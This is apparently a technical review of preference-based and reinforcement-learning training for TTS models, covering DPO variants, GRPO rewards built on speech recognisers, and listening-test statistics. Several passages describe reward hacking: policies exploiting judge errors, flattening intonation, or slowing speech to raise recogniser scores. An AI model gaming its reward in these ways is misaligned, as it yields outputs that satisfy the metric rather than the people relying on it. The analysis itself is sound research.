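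With 50 prompts, the true win rate could plausibly be between 69% and 90%, and even 69% would be a clear improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the sound. The reward also scored wording, favouring casual phrases and short sentences, and the raters heard complete responses, so some may have preferred the trained model because of what it said. No version was trained on a simpler reward such as UTMOS, so the result does not show that GSRM's elaborate reasoning was necessary.

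Neither UniSRM nor REAL has been tested this way, because neither team used its judge to train a speech generator. Computing time may be one obstacle. UniSRM took about nine seconds per evaluation step, and UTMOS would be far quicker on the same hardware. GSRM's training run needed repeated judgements of every response to reduce noise.

A judge can be accurate on a fixed benchmark and still be vulnerable to reward hacking. Nobody designed the benchmark's clips to exploit the judge's mistakes, but training can push the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates. With SpeechJudge, for example, a policy might score higher by making its speech cleaner and flatter, and the judge's benchmark accuracy would stay the same because the test clips don't change.

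The KL penalty limits how far this can go, and both listening tests suggest that it did not go far enough to outweigh the benefits. But each test compared only finished models with the original. Neither paper reports listening tests at successive stages of training, which would show whether listeners' preference kept rising with the judge's score.

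## Experiments that train on preference pairs

In most published experiments that train TTS models on preference pairs, a fixed rule or a program chose the better output, and people only checked a sample of the pairs or judged the finished model. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) notes that the chosen speech can be the best of several outputs from the model, or it can come from a recording or a stronger synthesizer. Speech from these outside sources is usually better than the model's own, but training on it has often produced worse results.

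### Recordings against the model's own speech

SpeechAlign always treated a recording of a person as preferable to the model's output. Its system has two models in sequence. The first turns text into a coarse layer of speech tokens, and the second adds seven finer layers. A decoder then turns the tokens into sound. The second model was trained on coarse tokens from real recordings, but in use it receives tokens generated by the first model. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch. Speech produced from the recordings' tokens had a WER of 5.9% and a speaker similarity of 0.93, compared with 7.2% and 0.87 for speech produced from the first model's tokens.

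To narrow the gap, the team took 50,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks, and had the first model generate its own tokens for each transcript. Each pair used the recording's tokens as the chosen output and the model's tokens as the rejected one, so nobody labelled the pairs. As a check, people compared 100 of the pairs after the rest of the system had turned the tokens into sound. They preferred the recording's version in 71% of cases and the model's in 8%, and called the other 21% ties.

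The rule is therefore right on average, but in 29 of the 100 pairs, training treats the recording as the clear winner even though people judged the pair a tie or preferred the other sample. Excluding ties, the recording won about 90% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If people had labeled the pairs, the recording's occasional losses would have discouraged DPO from pushing the margin far beyond 2.2. Because the rule always labels the recording the winner, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

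The team ran three rounds of DPO, each time using new samples from the current model as the rejected outputs. After the third round, the WER was 0.8 points lower than at the start and speaker similarity had reached 0.90. In side-by-side comparisons with the original model, listeners chose the third-round model more often than they chose the first-round model. One round of training on the pairs also lowered the WER of a much smaller model, with 130 million parameters, from 11.4% to 9.3%.

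PPO and best-of-N sampling also beat the original model in listening tests. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of several samples for each text, so selection alone can provide some of the benefit of training, but every sentence has to be generated several times. DPO, PPO and best-of-N all improved speech in voices from VCTK, a dataset whose speakers were absent from the preference pairs. A fourth method, chain-of-hindsight, trained the model on both versions of each sentence, with the words "high-quality" or "low-quality" in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues do not list it among the methods that were significantly better than the original.

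Training on only the chosen tokens did not improve the speech and may have made it worse. The benefit therefore came from the contrast between chosen and rejected tokens rather than from more exposure to recordings. Training on 250,000 pairs gave no larger gain than training on 50,000.

In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, Zhang and colleagues claimed to be the first to align speech language models "by learning from human feedback". In the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they replaced "human feedback" with "preference optimization". The new wording is more accurate because people only checked the pairs and judged the results. The team suggested that real human preferences, collected separately for sound quality, rhythm and timbre, might work better.

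### The model's own samples, ranked by software

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, compared two ways of making preference pairs without human labels. They trained a TTS model with 1.15 billion parameters on about 55,000 hours of English and had it read each LibriSpeech text ten times. The first method followed SpeechAlign's rule, with the recording as the chosen output and a random reading as the rejected one. The second used software to rank the ten readings by speaker similarity, then took the chosen output from the top 20% and the rejected one from the bottom 20%.

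Pairs of generated readings gave better WER, speaker similarity and UTMOS results than pairs in which the chosen speech was a recording. With recordings as the chosen speech, the model ranked the chosen output above the rejected one in 99.9% of pairs after only 20 updates. It evidently relied on some trivial difference between natural and generated tokens, and could do this without learning what makes speech clear or lifelike. In the SpeechJudge tests, deepfake detectors similarly recognised nearly every recording but could not judge naturalness.

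Selecting pairs by similarity, WER or UTMOS improved the chosen metric most, but it also improved the other two. Adding up a reading's ranks on all three metrics gave the most balanced gains, though good ranks on two metrics can offset a terrible one on the third. Ranks run from 0 (best) to 9, so a reading that comes first on similarity and UTMOS but last on WER has a total of 9, the same as a reading that comes fourth on all three.

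The results show the average, best and worst of ten readings on each metric:

| | Average | Best of ten | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER before DPO (%) | 4.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| WER after DPO (%) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Speaker similarity before DPO | 0.635 | 0.722 | 0.520 |
| Speaker similarity after DPO | 0.667 | 0.732 | 0.592 |
| UTMOS before DPO | 3.80 | 4.14 | 3.30 |
| UTMOS after DPO | 4.23 | 4.31 | 3.75 |

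DPO improved the worst readings far more than the best ones, which fits the theory that preference training changes how likely the model is to produce readings it could already produce. An average reading after DPO still had more errors and lower similarity than the best of ten readings from the original model, so a developer who can generate ten readings and pick one may do better on a single metric without DPO. The smaller spread in scores makes the system more dependable, but it could also mean that the readings have become more alike.

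Tian and colleagues emphasise that the trained model surpassed human recordings on two metrics, similarity (where the recordings scored 0.625) and UTMOS (4.08). But the model already beat the recordings on similarity before DPO, which suggests that the metric rewards close imitation of the three-second sample rather than sounding like the same person on another occasion. The team had also used UTMOS to help select the training pairs. The introduction to an early draft claims that human assessments confirmed gains beyond the metrics used for selection, but the draft says only that native English speakers compared 30 utterances and gives no result.

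In *Koel-TTS*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) also ranked a model's own outputs, using speech recognition and speaker verification. They wanted to stop the model from producing sounds or words that the text did not call for. The system also uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the text and voice sample during generation, so its quality does not come from the preference pairs alone.

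Preference pairs can also improve models that did not produce them. *Advancing Zero-shot Text-to-Speech Intelligibility across Diverse Domains via Preference Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Intelligibility Preference Speech Dataset (INTP). Training on it improved several TTS models with different architectures, even CosyVoice 2, which was already more intelligible than the others. The pairs concern intelligibility, but training on them also improved naturalness, voice similarity and sound quality. Vu and colleagues list INTP among the speech datasets that rank candidates by recognition or speaker metrics, so its labels also appear to come from software. In the SpeechJudge experiment, training on INTP improved naturalness about as much as training on human labels did, though the margins of error were wide.

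Speech qualities can conflict within a single preference pair, since the clearer reading may be less lively. *MPO* (Xia et al., 2025) builds preference sets that cover several dimensions and adds a regularisation term to prevent the degradation that often accompanies DPO. It reports better intelligibility, speaker similarity and prosody than its baseline systems.

### Labels without pairs

Methods for unpaired data use outputs that are individually labeled as desirable or undesirable, so they can also learn from sentences that the model always gets wrong. KTO, the best-known method of this kind for text models, is based on the assumption that people are loss-averse. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* reports that TKTO, a token-level relative of KTO for speech, could use six times as much training data because it does not need paired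 data.

Two early speech methods, UNO and RIO, also work without preference pairs. According to Yao and colleagues, UNO accounts for the uncertainty in subjective ratings, and RIO selects its examples by a reverse procedure based on Bayesian principles. The annotation studies show why UNO's approach is useful: a single listener's label can have a 40% chance of contradicting the panel, so a training method should not treat it as certain.

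A simple calculation shows what allowing for uncertainty can do. Suppose that a label is right with probability $q$. The average DPO loss for a margin $m$ is then

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is smallest at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.6$ the best margin is only 0.4, whereas ordinary DPO with a single label pushes the margin up without limit. This is not UNO's own formula, but it shows why uncertain labels call for smaller changes to the model. RIO avoids the listener's uncertainty by letting a procedure select the examples, although the procedure can make mistakes of its own.

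### Pairs built for one trait

Some developers choose pairs that differ in the one quality they want to change, such as emphasis in EmpDPO. Emo-DPO does this for emotion, using pairs in which one output is emotionally preferable to the other. According to *Emo-LiPO* (2026), such methods identify better samples but do not represent degrees of emotion, so they do not teach a model the difference between slight and strong anger.

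If every pair prefers an angry reading to a neutral one, a model can satisfy all of them by always sounding furious, even when a user asks for slight anger. *Emo-LiPO* proposes ranking whole lists of readings by intensity instead. Pairs could carry the same information if the input specified slight anger and the rejected reading was furious, so the limitation is partly in the choice of pairs and not only in the pairwise loss.

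In *AlignDPO*, Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues at ConnexAI (2026) built preference pairs to stop a model from skipping, repeating or inventing words. They started with a 530-million-parameter model that they had trained from scratch on 980 hours of speech. The model produced 20 to 30 readings for each combination of text and voice sample, and a speech recogniser sorted them into readings with the correct words and readings with errors. A sentence of fewer than ten words could contain one wrong word and still pass, but any missing word counted as a failure.

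Within each group, the method then compared readings on errors, voice similarity and how well the sound lined up with the text. One alignment measure counted speech sounds that lasted at least twice as long as the average in the voice sample, to detect readings that get stuck. The method then applied a Pareto ranking, which favours readings that no other reading beats on every measure. It kept a pair only if the chosen reading also had the higher voice similarity and two recognisers agreed about both readings. This produced 156,000 pairs, or about 1,600 hours of speech, without any human labels.

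AlignDPO adds a second term to the DPO loss. As the model generates speech, a few of its attention heads (the components that look up earlier parts of the input) track which part of the text it is reading. In a good reading, they move from left to right without skipping or going back. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from speech recognition, measures how closely a head follows such a path:

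$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}} = -\frac{1}{L}\log\sum_{\pi}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\tilde A_{t,\pi_t}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the text, $T$ is the number of speech tokens, and $\tilde A_{t,j}$ is the attention from speech token $t$ to text position $j$, with an extra position for "none". The sum covers every path $\pi$ that goes through the text in order, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. The score identified three of the model's 336 attention heads as tracking the model's place in the text. During DPO, the extra term trains these three heads to follow the text more closely, but only on the chosen readings.

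On 706 English test sentences, plain DPO reduced the word error rate (WER) from 14.2% to 7.0%, and AlignDPO's added term reduced it further to 5.2%. An automatic detector flagged missing, repeated or invented words in 29.8% of the original model's readings, 15.0% after DPO and 11.3% after AlignDPO. The share of readings with at least four such errors fell from 4.4% to 1.4% after DPO and 0.6% after AlignDPO. AlignDPO's improvements over DPO in WER and flagged readings were statistically significant. Most of the total improvement came from DPO itself, which started from a model that made many errors.

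About half of the detector's alarms were false, so the percentages overstate how often the models failed. People checked about 53 clips from each system without knowing which system made them, and found errors in 24 clips from the original model, 10 after DPO and 5 after AlignDPO. These clips were evidently harder than the full test, because 24 out of 53 is a higher error rate than the detector gave for the original model, even with its false alarms. The check therefore confirms the order of the three systems but not the size of the differences. In a separate listening study, people also preferred the naturalness of AlignDPO's speech to that of the other two systems.

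Constraining the attention heads more strongly did not help. When Zhou and colleagues applied the CTC term to all the data in ordinary training, the three heads became extremely focused, but the detector still flagged 28.6% of readings. Running DPO on that model lowered the rate to 14.3%, about the same as DPO alone. The reason may be that a sharply focused head can still attend to the wrong place, but the experiments do not establish this.

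### Whether better examples make better teachers

Using recordings as the chosen speech gave mixed results. SpeechAlign improved with them, but Tian and colleagues got better results from the model's own samples. Vu and colleagues report that Koel-TTS got worse under its default DPO settings with recordings as the chosen outputs. They also report that recordings worked less well than synthetic pairs in a study of non-verbal sounds.

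To find out why, they trained two public TTS models, CosyVoice with 300 million parameters and GPT-SoVITS v4. The chosen output in each pair was speech from either LibriTTS, a set of audiobook recordings prepared for TTS, or Qwen3-TTS, a stronger synthesizer with 1.7 billion parameters. The rejected output was the model's own reading. No person labelled the pairs, and the evaluation used only automatic measures.

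Outside speech has to be converted into the student model's own tokens before the student can learn from it, and this can remove the qualities that made the speech a good example. Vu and colleagues tested this by converting the speech into CosyVoice's tokens and back into sound. The recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility over CosyVoice's own output, but the Qwen3-TTS speech kept its advantage. Its WER rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%, still below CosyVoice's 4.2%.

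Conversion also raised the recordings' NISQA score from 4.07 to 4.35, close to CosyVoice's 4.36. The student's decoder had made them sound more like its own output, which removed some of their apparent faults but also made them less clear. SpeechAlign could gain more from recordings because their tokens still gave a WER 1.3 points lower than the model's tokens.

Direct training on the two kinds of speech produced these error rates, with the result for recordings first and the result for Qwen3-TTS speech second:

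| WER (%), recordings / Qwen3-TTS | CosyVoice, LibriTTS test | CosyVoice, Seed-TTS test | GPT-SoVITS, LibriTTS test | GPT-SoVITS, Seed-TTS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87 | 4.27 | 9.50 | 4.27 |
| DPO | 4.59 / 3.27 | 6.33 / 2.60 | 18.12 / 7.54 | 5.25 / 4.46 |
| WPO | 4.81 / 3.22 | 6.58 / 3.29 | 13.03 / 7.59 | 4.58 / 4.77 |
| APO-zero | 3.73 / 3.32 | 3.70 / 2.65 | 11.78 / 6.73 | 3.83 / 4.00 |
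| NCA | 3.76 / 3.62 | 3.74 / 3.24 | 9.71 / 7.20 | 3.97 / 4.52 |

Training on synthetic speech gave a lower error rate than training on recordings in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The three exceptions were all for GPT-SoVITS on the Seed-TTS test, where synthetic speech usually gave no improvement over the untrained model. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The CosyVoice results are consistent enough to show that synthetic speech can make a model's pronunciation clearer than recordings can. They don't show whether it also makes intonation more natural.

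### Sensitivity to β

The other three losses in the table are variants of DPO. Write $u_w$ for the chosen output's score, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and $u_l$ for the rejected output's. The per-pair losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u_w - u_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{APO\text{-}zero}} = 1 - \sigma(u_w) + \sigma(u_l),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_l).$$

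Weighted preference optimization (WPO) uses the DPO loss but gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. It shares DPO's weakness that both outputs can become less likely. Anchored preference optimization (APO-zero) separately rewards the model for making the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) does the same, but only up to a point for the chosen output, whose part of the loss is lowest at $u_w = \log 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model reaches this point when the whole chosen sequence is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely as under the reference model.

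Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice on the recordings with each loss at two values of $\beta$. Besides the error rates, they measured how the log-likelihood of two fixed sets of speech changed, one from the recordings and one from CosyVoice before training:

| Loss | $\beta$ | WER, LibriTTS test (%) | WER, Seed-TTS test (%) | Change per token, recordings | Change per token, old output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
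| Before training | – | 3.87 | 4.27 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59 | 6.33 | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78 | 63.02 | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81 | 6.58 | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57 | 49.08 | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73 | 3.70 | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77 | 3.77 | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76 | 3.74 | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67 | 3.39 | +0.061 | −7.078 |

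When $\beta$ was lowered to 0.01, the DPO model got almost two thirds of the words wrong on the Seed-TTS test, while APO-zero and NCA hardly changed. With a tenth of the $\beta$, the log-probabilities must move ten times as far to produce the same margin, and DPO achieved this by making both the recordings and the model's old output much less likely. The probability of a typical token in the recordings fell by about 30% at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about 97% at $\beta = 0.01$. APO-zero and NCA have a separate term for the chosen output, which apparently prevented this drop. They also made their old output far less likely, but they continued to give the recordings slightly more probability than before.

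Tian and colleagues, in contrast, got their best DPO results at $\beta = 0.01$. Their preferred pairs contained only generated speech, and they stopped after about 300 large updates at a low learning rate because they had found DPO sensitive to the number of updates. Vu and colleagues made 36,000 updates, training on 36,000 pairs two at a time for two passes. A small $\beta$ loosens the tie to the reference model, while a short run gives the model less time to drift. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but the best $\beta$ evidently depends on the pairs and the length of training.

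Length normalisation can also make the choice of $\beta$ less critical. Tian and colleagues found that ordinary DPO made the generated speech longer than the recordings. Normalisation reduced this effect and gave similar results at $\beta$ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, but the best model without it still scored higher than any model with it.

### Why a more likely target does not mean better speech

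Changes in the likelihood of the chosen speech did not consistently predict whether training damaged the model. In the CosyVoice runs with recordings, this likelihood fell for the two losses that damaged the model and rose for the two that did not. But with Qwen3-TTS as the teacher, DPO lowered the likelihood of the teacher's speech by 0.318 per token and still reduced CosyVoice's WER from 3.87% to 3.27%. With recordings as the teacher, APO-zero raised the recordings' likelihood by 0.138 per token for GPT-SoVITS, but GPT-SoVITS's WER on the LibriTTS test rose from 9.50% to 11.78%.

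The size of the probabilities helps to explain this. Before training, CosyVoice's average log-likelihood on the recordings was −2.729 per token. For an utterance of 250 tokens, the total is about −682, a probability of roughly $10^{-296}$. An increase of 0.083 per token makes the utterance about a billion times as likely, but its probability is still only around $10^{-287}$. The model will practically never produce that exact sequence. Listeners will hear one of the many other sequences it might produce, and we can infer little about those from one recording's likelihood.

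The likelihood calculation also uses teacher forcing, so the model can improve at continuing a correct reading without getting better at recovering from its own mistakes. Averaging over tokens hides the few that determine whether a word is spoken correctly. Conversely, when DPO makes a teacher's exact reading less likely, the probability can move to other readings that are just as clear. Vu and colleagues do not test these explanations, and they caution that the likelihood changes may not have caused the changes in speech.

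Distance from the original model was no better as a guide to errors. Direct DPO training on Qwen3-TTS speech moved CosyVoice further from its starting point than a more gradual method did, as measured by KL divergence on fixed speech, but CosyVoice made fewer errors after the direct training.

That gradual method, called Bridge, is meant to make the chosen speech easier for the student to learn from. The first part of each target comes from the teacher, and the student generates the rest. With a ratio of 0.6, for example, the student might continue from a recording of "I thought you were" to the end of the sentence. After one pass over these mixed targets, training continues with complete teacher readings and new rejected samples.

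For CosyVoice with recordings, DPO raised the WER from 3.87% to 4.59% when training was direct and to 4.26% with Bridge. With Qwen3-TTS speech, DPO's WER on a set of 1,000 utterances fell from 3.91% to 3.19% after the first stage of Bridge, which used mixed targets, but rose to 4.23% after the second, which used complete targets. The rise between the two stages was 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.50).

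One possible reason is that the second stage used samples from the improved model as rejected outputs, so DPO may have trained the model to avoid what it had just learned. But the chosen targets also changed and the optimizer restarted at the same point, so the experiment can't separate the causes. Further rounds of preference training have had mixed results elsewhere too. SpeechAlign improved over three rounds, whereas Vu and colleagues note that Tian's team saw results deteriorate after an additional round.

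Bridge's most impressive result is doubtful. When GPT-SoVITS was trained on recordings with DPO, its WER on the LibriTTS test was 18.12% with direct training and 9.50% with Bridge, the same as the original model's. APO-zero and NCA with Bridge also scored 9.50%, and all three models matched the original's speaker similarity and NISQA score to the last digit, yet their scores on the Seed-TTS test differed from one another and from the original's. Such an exact match across three losses is unlikely, and the LibriTTS evaluation may have scored the original model's speech by mistake. On the Seed-TTS test, DPO with Bridge had a WER of 4.87%, better than direct training's 5.25% but worse than the original model's 4.27%.

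Even the clearest gains in intelligibility came with losses on other measures. Direct WPO training with Qwen3-TTS speech lowered CosyVoice's WER on the LibriTTS test from 3.87% to 3.22% and raised its NISQA score from 4.48 to 4.54, but speaker similarity fell from 0.731 to 0.715. Without a listening test, it is unknown whether listeners would notice the small drop in similarity or prefer the clearer speech anyway.

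## Experiments that train on computed rewards

A preference pair records which of two readings is better but not by how much. Training on a computed reward uses each reading's score directly. For each sentence, the model generates a group of readings, often eight, and a speech recogniser, a speaker-verification network or a quality predictor scores the audio. GRPO then updates the model to make higher-scoring readings more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch for scoring.

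The strongest argument for this approach is that the user's text already contains the correct answer. If the input is "I thought you were coming on Thursday" and the recogniser transcribes the generated speech as those same words, the reading passes, so the developer needs neither a listener nor a recording of the sentence. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained this way on 1.6 million text prompts.

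Training on computed rewards still requires the system to generate audio. In *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, a training step with a batch of 128 took about 17 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, and the acoustic model used the largest share of that time.

### A recogniser as the judge

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, took both parts of their reward from Whisper. One part is the CER of Whisper's transcript. The other is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when Whisper considers the correct text probable given the audio. Two formulas convert these measurements to a scale from 0 to 1, and a weighted harmonic mean combines them:

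$$R_{\mathrm{CER}} = 1 - \tanh(3\,\mathrm{CER}), \qquad R_{\mathrm{NLL}} = e^{-\mathrm{NLL}/3}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.6/R_{\mathrm{CER}} + 0.4/R_{\mathrm{NLL}}}$$

The harmonic mean stops a good score on one part from hiding a bad score on the other. If $R_{\mathrm{CER}}$ is 0.1 and $R_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is 0.9, an ordinary weighted average would be 0.42, but the harmonic mean is only 0.16.

The reward includes the NLL because modern systems make few errors. Most of the roughly 8,000 clips that Liu and colleagues examined had an $R_{\mathrm{CER}}$ of exactly 1. When all eight readings of a sentence are free of errors, they all get the same CER reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The NLL still separates them, but by how easily Whisper recognises each one, which may not be what listeners care about.

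The team trained CosyVoice 2 on 4,000 sentences, about 90% of them Chinese or English. Ten native speakers of each language then rated the naturalness of 30 samples:

| CosyVoice 2 | Chinese | English | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate before training (%) | 1.41 | 2.46 | 12.45 | 8.58 |
| Error rate after training on CER and NLL (%) | 1.07 | 2.30 | 9.09 | 6.16 |
| Error rate of human recordings (%) | 1.33 | 2.10 | 8.53 | 7.43 |
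| MOS before training | 4.42 | 4.22 | 4.10 | 4.18 |
| MOS after training on CER alone | 4.44 | 4.26 | 4.15 | 4.23 |
| MOS after training on CER and NLL | 4.58 | 4.43 | 4.29 | 4.30 |

The gains in MOS from the combined reward are small but statistically significant in all four languages. So a reward that measures only words can make speech sound more natural, at least for this model. Whisper also measured the errors, except in Chinese, where a different recogniser confirmed the improvement. In Chinese and Korean, the recognisers made fewer errors on the trained model's speech than on the human recordings, but this does not mean the model speaks better than a person.

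The same training reduced the error rate of Llasa-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, much further, from 7.73% to 1.30% on Chinese and from 4.95% to 2.17% on English, but listeners heard no significant improvement in naturalness. Liu and colleagues did not include the ratings in their paper and left the cause to future work. One possible cause is that Llasa's tokens, unlike CosyVoice 2's, go straight to a decoder and must encode the whole sound, so training on word accuracy can more easily change the delivery as well.

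### Several rewards at once

Developers can add a term to the reward for each fault they want to remove. Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale*, did this at Tencent with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llasa. Their reward has five terms:

- intelligibility, as measured by Whisper
- speaker similarity
- length, which earns 1 if the speaking rate is close to that of the voice sample and 0 otherwise
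- entropy, a penalty when the model is more uncertain about its next token than it is on high-quality samples
- pauses, which earns 1 if the pauses match an approved pattern and 0 otherwise

The approved patterns came from DeepSeek-R1, a text model that was given a few annotated examples and wrote several plausible ways to divide each sentence. During training, Whisper's timestamps located the silences in the generated audio, and rules converted their durations into pause symbols to compare with the approved patterns. Zhong and colleagues describe this term as aligned with human preference, although no person chose the patterns for the training texts.

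They then measured the effect of adding the terms one after another:

| Reward terms | CER, Chinese (%) | MOS, Chinese | WER, English (%) | MOS, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.59 | 3.68 | 2.97 | 3.57 |
| Intelligibility and similarity | 1.31 | 3.77 | 2.66 | 3.69 |
| + length | 1.23 | 3.81 | 2.48 | 3.75 |
| + entropy | 1.12 | 4.01 | 2.25 | 3.90 |
| + pauses | 1.10 | 4.25 | 2.12 | 4.12 |

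The pause term hardly changed the Chinese error rate but raised the MOS by 0.24 points, the largest step in the table. The intelligibility and similarity terms together raised the MOS by only 0.09. Listeners therefore seem to have responded to something that the recogniser did not measure. In the paper's main comparison, ten people rated 100 utterances. The paper reports no margins of error for the ratings, and each term's contribution may depend on the order in which the team added the terms.

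All the terms except length had a weight of 1, but equal weights do not give rewards equal influence. GRPO adds the rewards together and then compares the totals, so the reward that varies most within a group decides the ranking. Suppose that four readings differ slightly in accuracy and completely in their pauses:

| Reading | Intelligibility | Pauses | Advantage if rewards are added first | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
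|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| D | 0.95 | 0 | −1.05 | −2 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them makes training penalise B, which has every word right, and favour C, which has an error. *GDPO*, a method for text models, therefore normalises each reward separately, and it outperformed GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. *M5-TTS* (2026) applies a similar idea to speech, normalising speaker similarity and pause rewards separately within each group of eight readings, then adding them with weights of 1 and 0.5. It applies the penalty for a wrong character to the stretch of audio where the error occurs. However, separate normalisation can make a trivial difference in one reward count as much as a large difference in another.

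### The Korean call-centre study

Shin and colleagues tested how a reward that measures only the words affects intonation. They continued training Llasa-1B on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman handling customer conversations. They applied GRPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. They evaluated the models on 50 utterances from real conversations between staff and customers.

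The GRPO reward had the same form as Liu and colleagues', with the same weights for CER and NLL. DPO ran for three rounds, each using 200 human choices between new pairs of readings from the current model. Each round used the model from the previous round as its reference.

To rank the results, 27 people aged 20 to 60 cast 596 votes in blind comparisons. They chose the clip with the more natural pitch and prosodic flow, or declared a tie. The last column below converts the Elo ratings into expected shares of wins against the starting model:

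| System | CER (%) | Elo rating | Expected wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 1150.1 | – |
| GRPO on CER and NLL | 2.20 | 753.7 | 9% |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 878.7 | 17% |
| DPO, round one | 5.80 | 1096.5 | 42% |
| DPO, round two | 3.60 | 1190.1 | 56% |
| DPO, round three | 3.30 | 1064.2 | 38% |
| Supertone | 2.98 | 1046.9 | 36% |
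| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 4.74 | 955.1 | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91 | 848.9 | 15% |

GRPO achieved the lowest error rate but also the lowest rating. Its speech varied less in pitch than the starting model's, and Shin and colleagues describe it as close to monotone. CER fell only from 2.90% to 2.20%, which is about ten characters in the whole test if the 50 utterances average 30 characters.

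Flat speech may have earned higher rewards because the starting model already made few errors, so the differences in reward between most readings came from the recogniser's confidence. That confidence may be highest for plain, regular delivery.

Adding speaker similarity to the reward made training unstable. The model spoke the text but often failed to produce an end marker, so the audio ran on. Shin and colleagues suspect that the model had partly hacked the reward. That explanation is incomplete, because the reward still included a CER term, which should have dropped sharply for such outputs. A breakdown of training is at least as plausible. Rewarding accuracy and similarity together does not always cause instability, since F5R-TTS and Zhong and colleagues both did so and improved on both measures.

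Of the three rounds of DPO, only the second produced a model rated higher than the starting model. Shin and colleagues write that the rating "rises to 1096.5" in round one. That is higher than GRPO's rating but 54 points lower than the starting model's, and round one began from the starting model. DPO did not restore intonation that GRPO had destroyed, because it never trained the GRPO model. All three rounds also had a higher CER than the starting model.

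The starting model was already rated above all three commercial systems, so that lead did not come from DPO. Fine-tuning on similar conversations probably gave the model an advantage over voices designed for general use.

### How much 596 votes can show

Round two leads the starting model by 40 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. Suppose that listeners really do prefer it 55.7% of the time. The number of direct votes needed to detect this with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is

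$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.557 \times 0.443}}{0.557 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 600.$$

The study had about that many votes in total, but it spread them over nine systems, which form 36 pairings. An even spread would give each pairing about 17 votes and its win rate a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way.

The Elo ratings are more precise than this, because a comparison between round two and ElevenLabs, for example, also helps to place round two relative to the starting model. For $K$ systems of similar quality with $m$ votes per pairing, the standard error of the difference between two ratings is roughly

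$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\sqrt{\frac{8}{mK}} \approx 40 \text{ points}.$$

The margin of error is then about 80 points, twice round two's lead. It is probably wider, because the same 27 people voted repeatedly on the same 50 utterances, so the results do not establish that any round of DPO improved on the starting model. Round three's deficit of 86 points is of borderline statistical significance.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the model learned less in later rounds because the chosen and rejected readings had become more alike. That could explain why progress stopped after round two, but not why the rating dropped by 126 points in round three.

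GRPO's loss of 396 points is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Shin and colleagues blame the reward rather than the algorithm, but their comparison changed both, along with the amount of training. DPO used 600 human choices, while GRPO used 1.6 million prompts, 400 times as many as Liu and colleagues used. Shin and colleagues report neither the strength of the KL penalty nor results from earlier stages of GRPO, so we can't rule out that a shorter run would have kept the intonation. Running DPO on pairs selected by CER would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

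### Speech that is too slow

Recognisers make fewer mistakes on slow speech, so a model can raise its reward by slowing down, as ByteDance's developers also found with Seed-TTS. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* proposes a penalty based on the median length $T_m$ of the readings in a group:

$$R_i = -\left|\frac{|y_i| - T_m}{T_m}\right|$$

A reading loses 0.2 if it is 20% longer or shorter than its group's median. This counters the advantage of slower readings within each group, but if the whole group slows down, the median length rises too. Zhong and colleagues' length term instead uses a fixed standard, the speaking rate of the voice sample.

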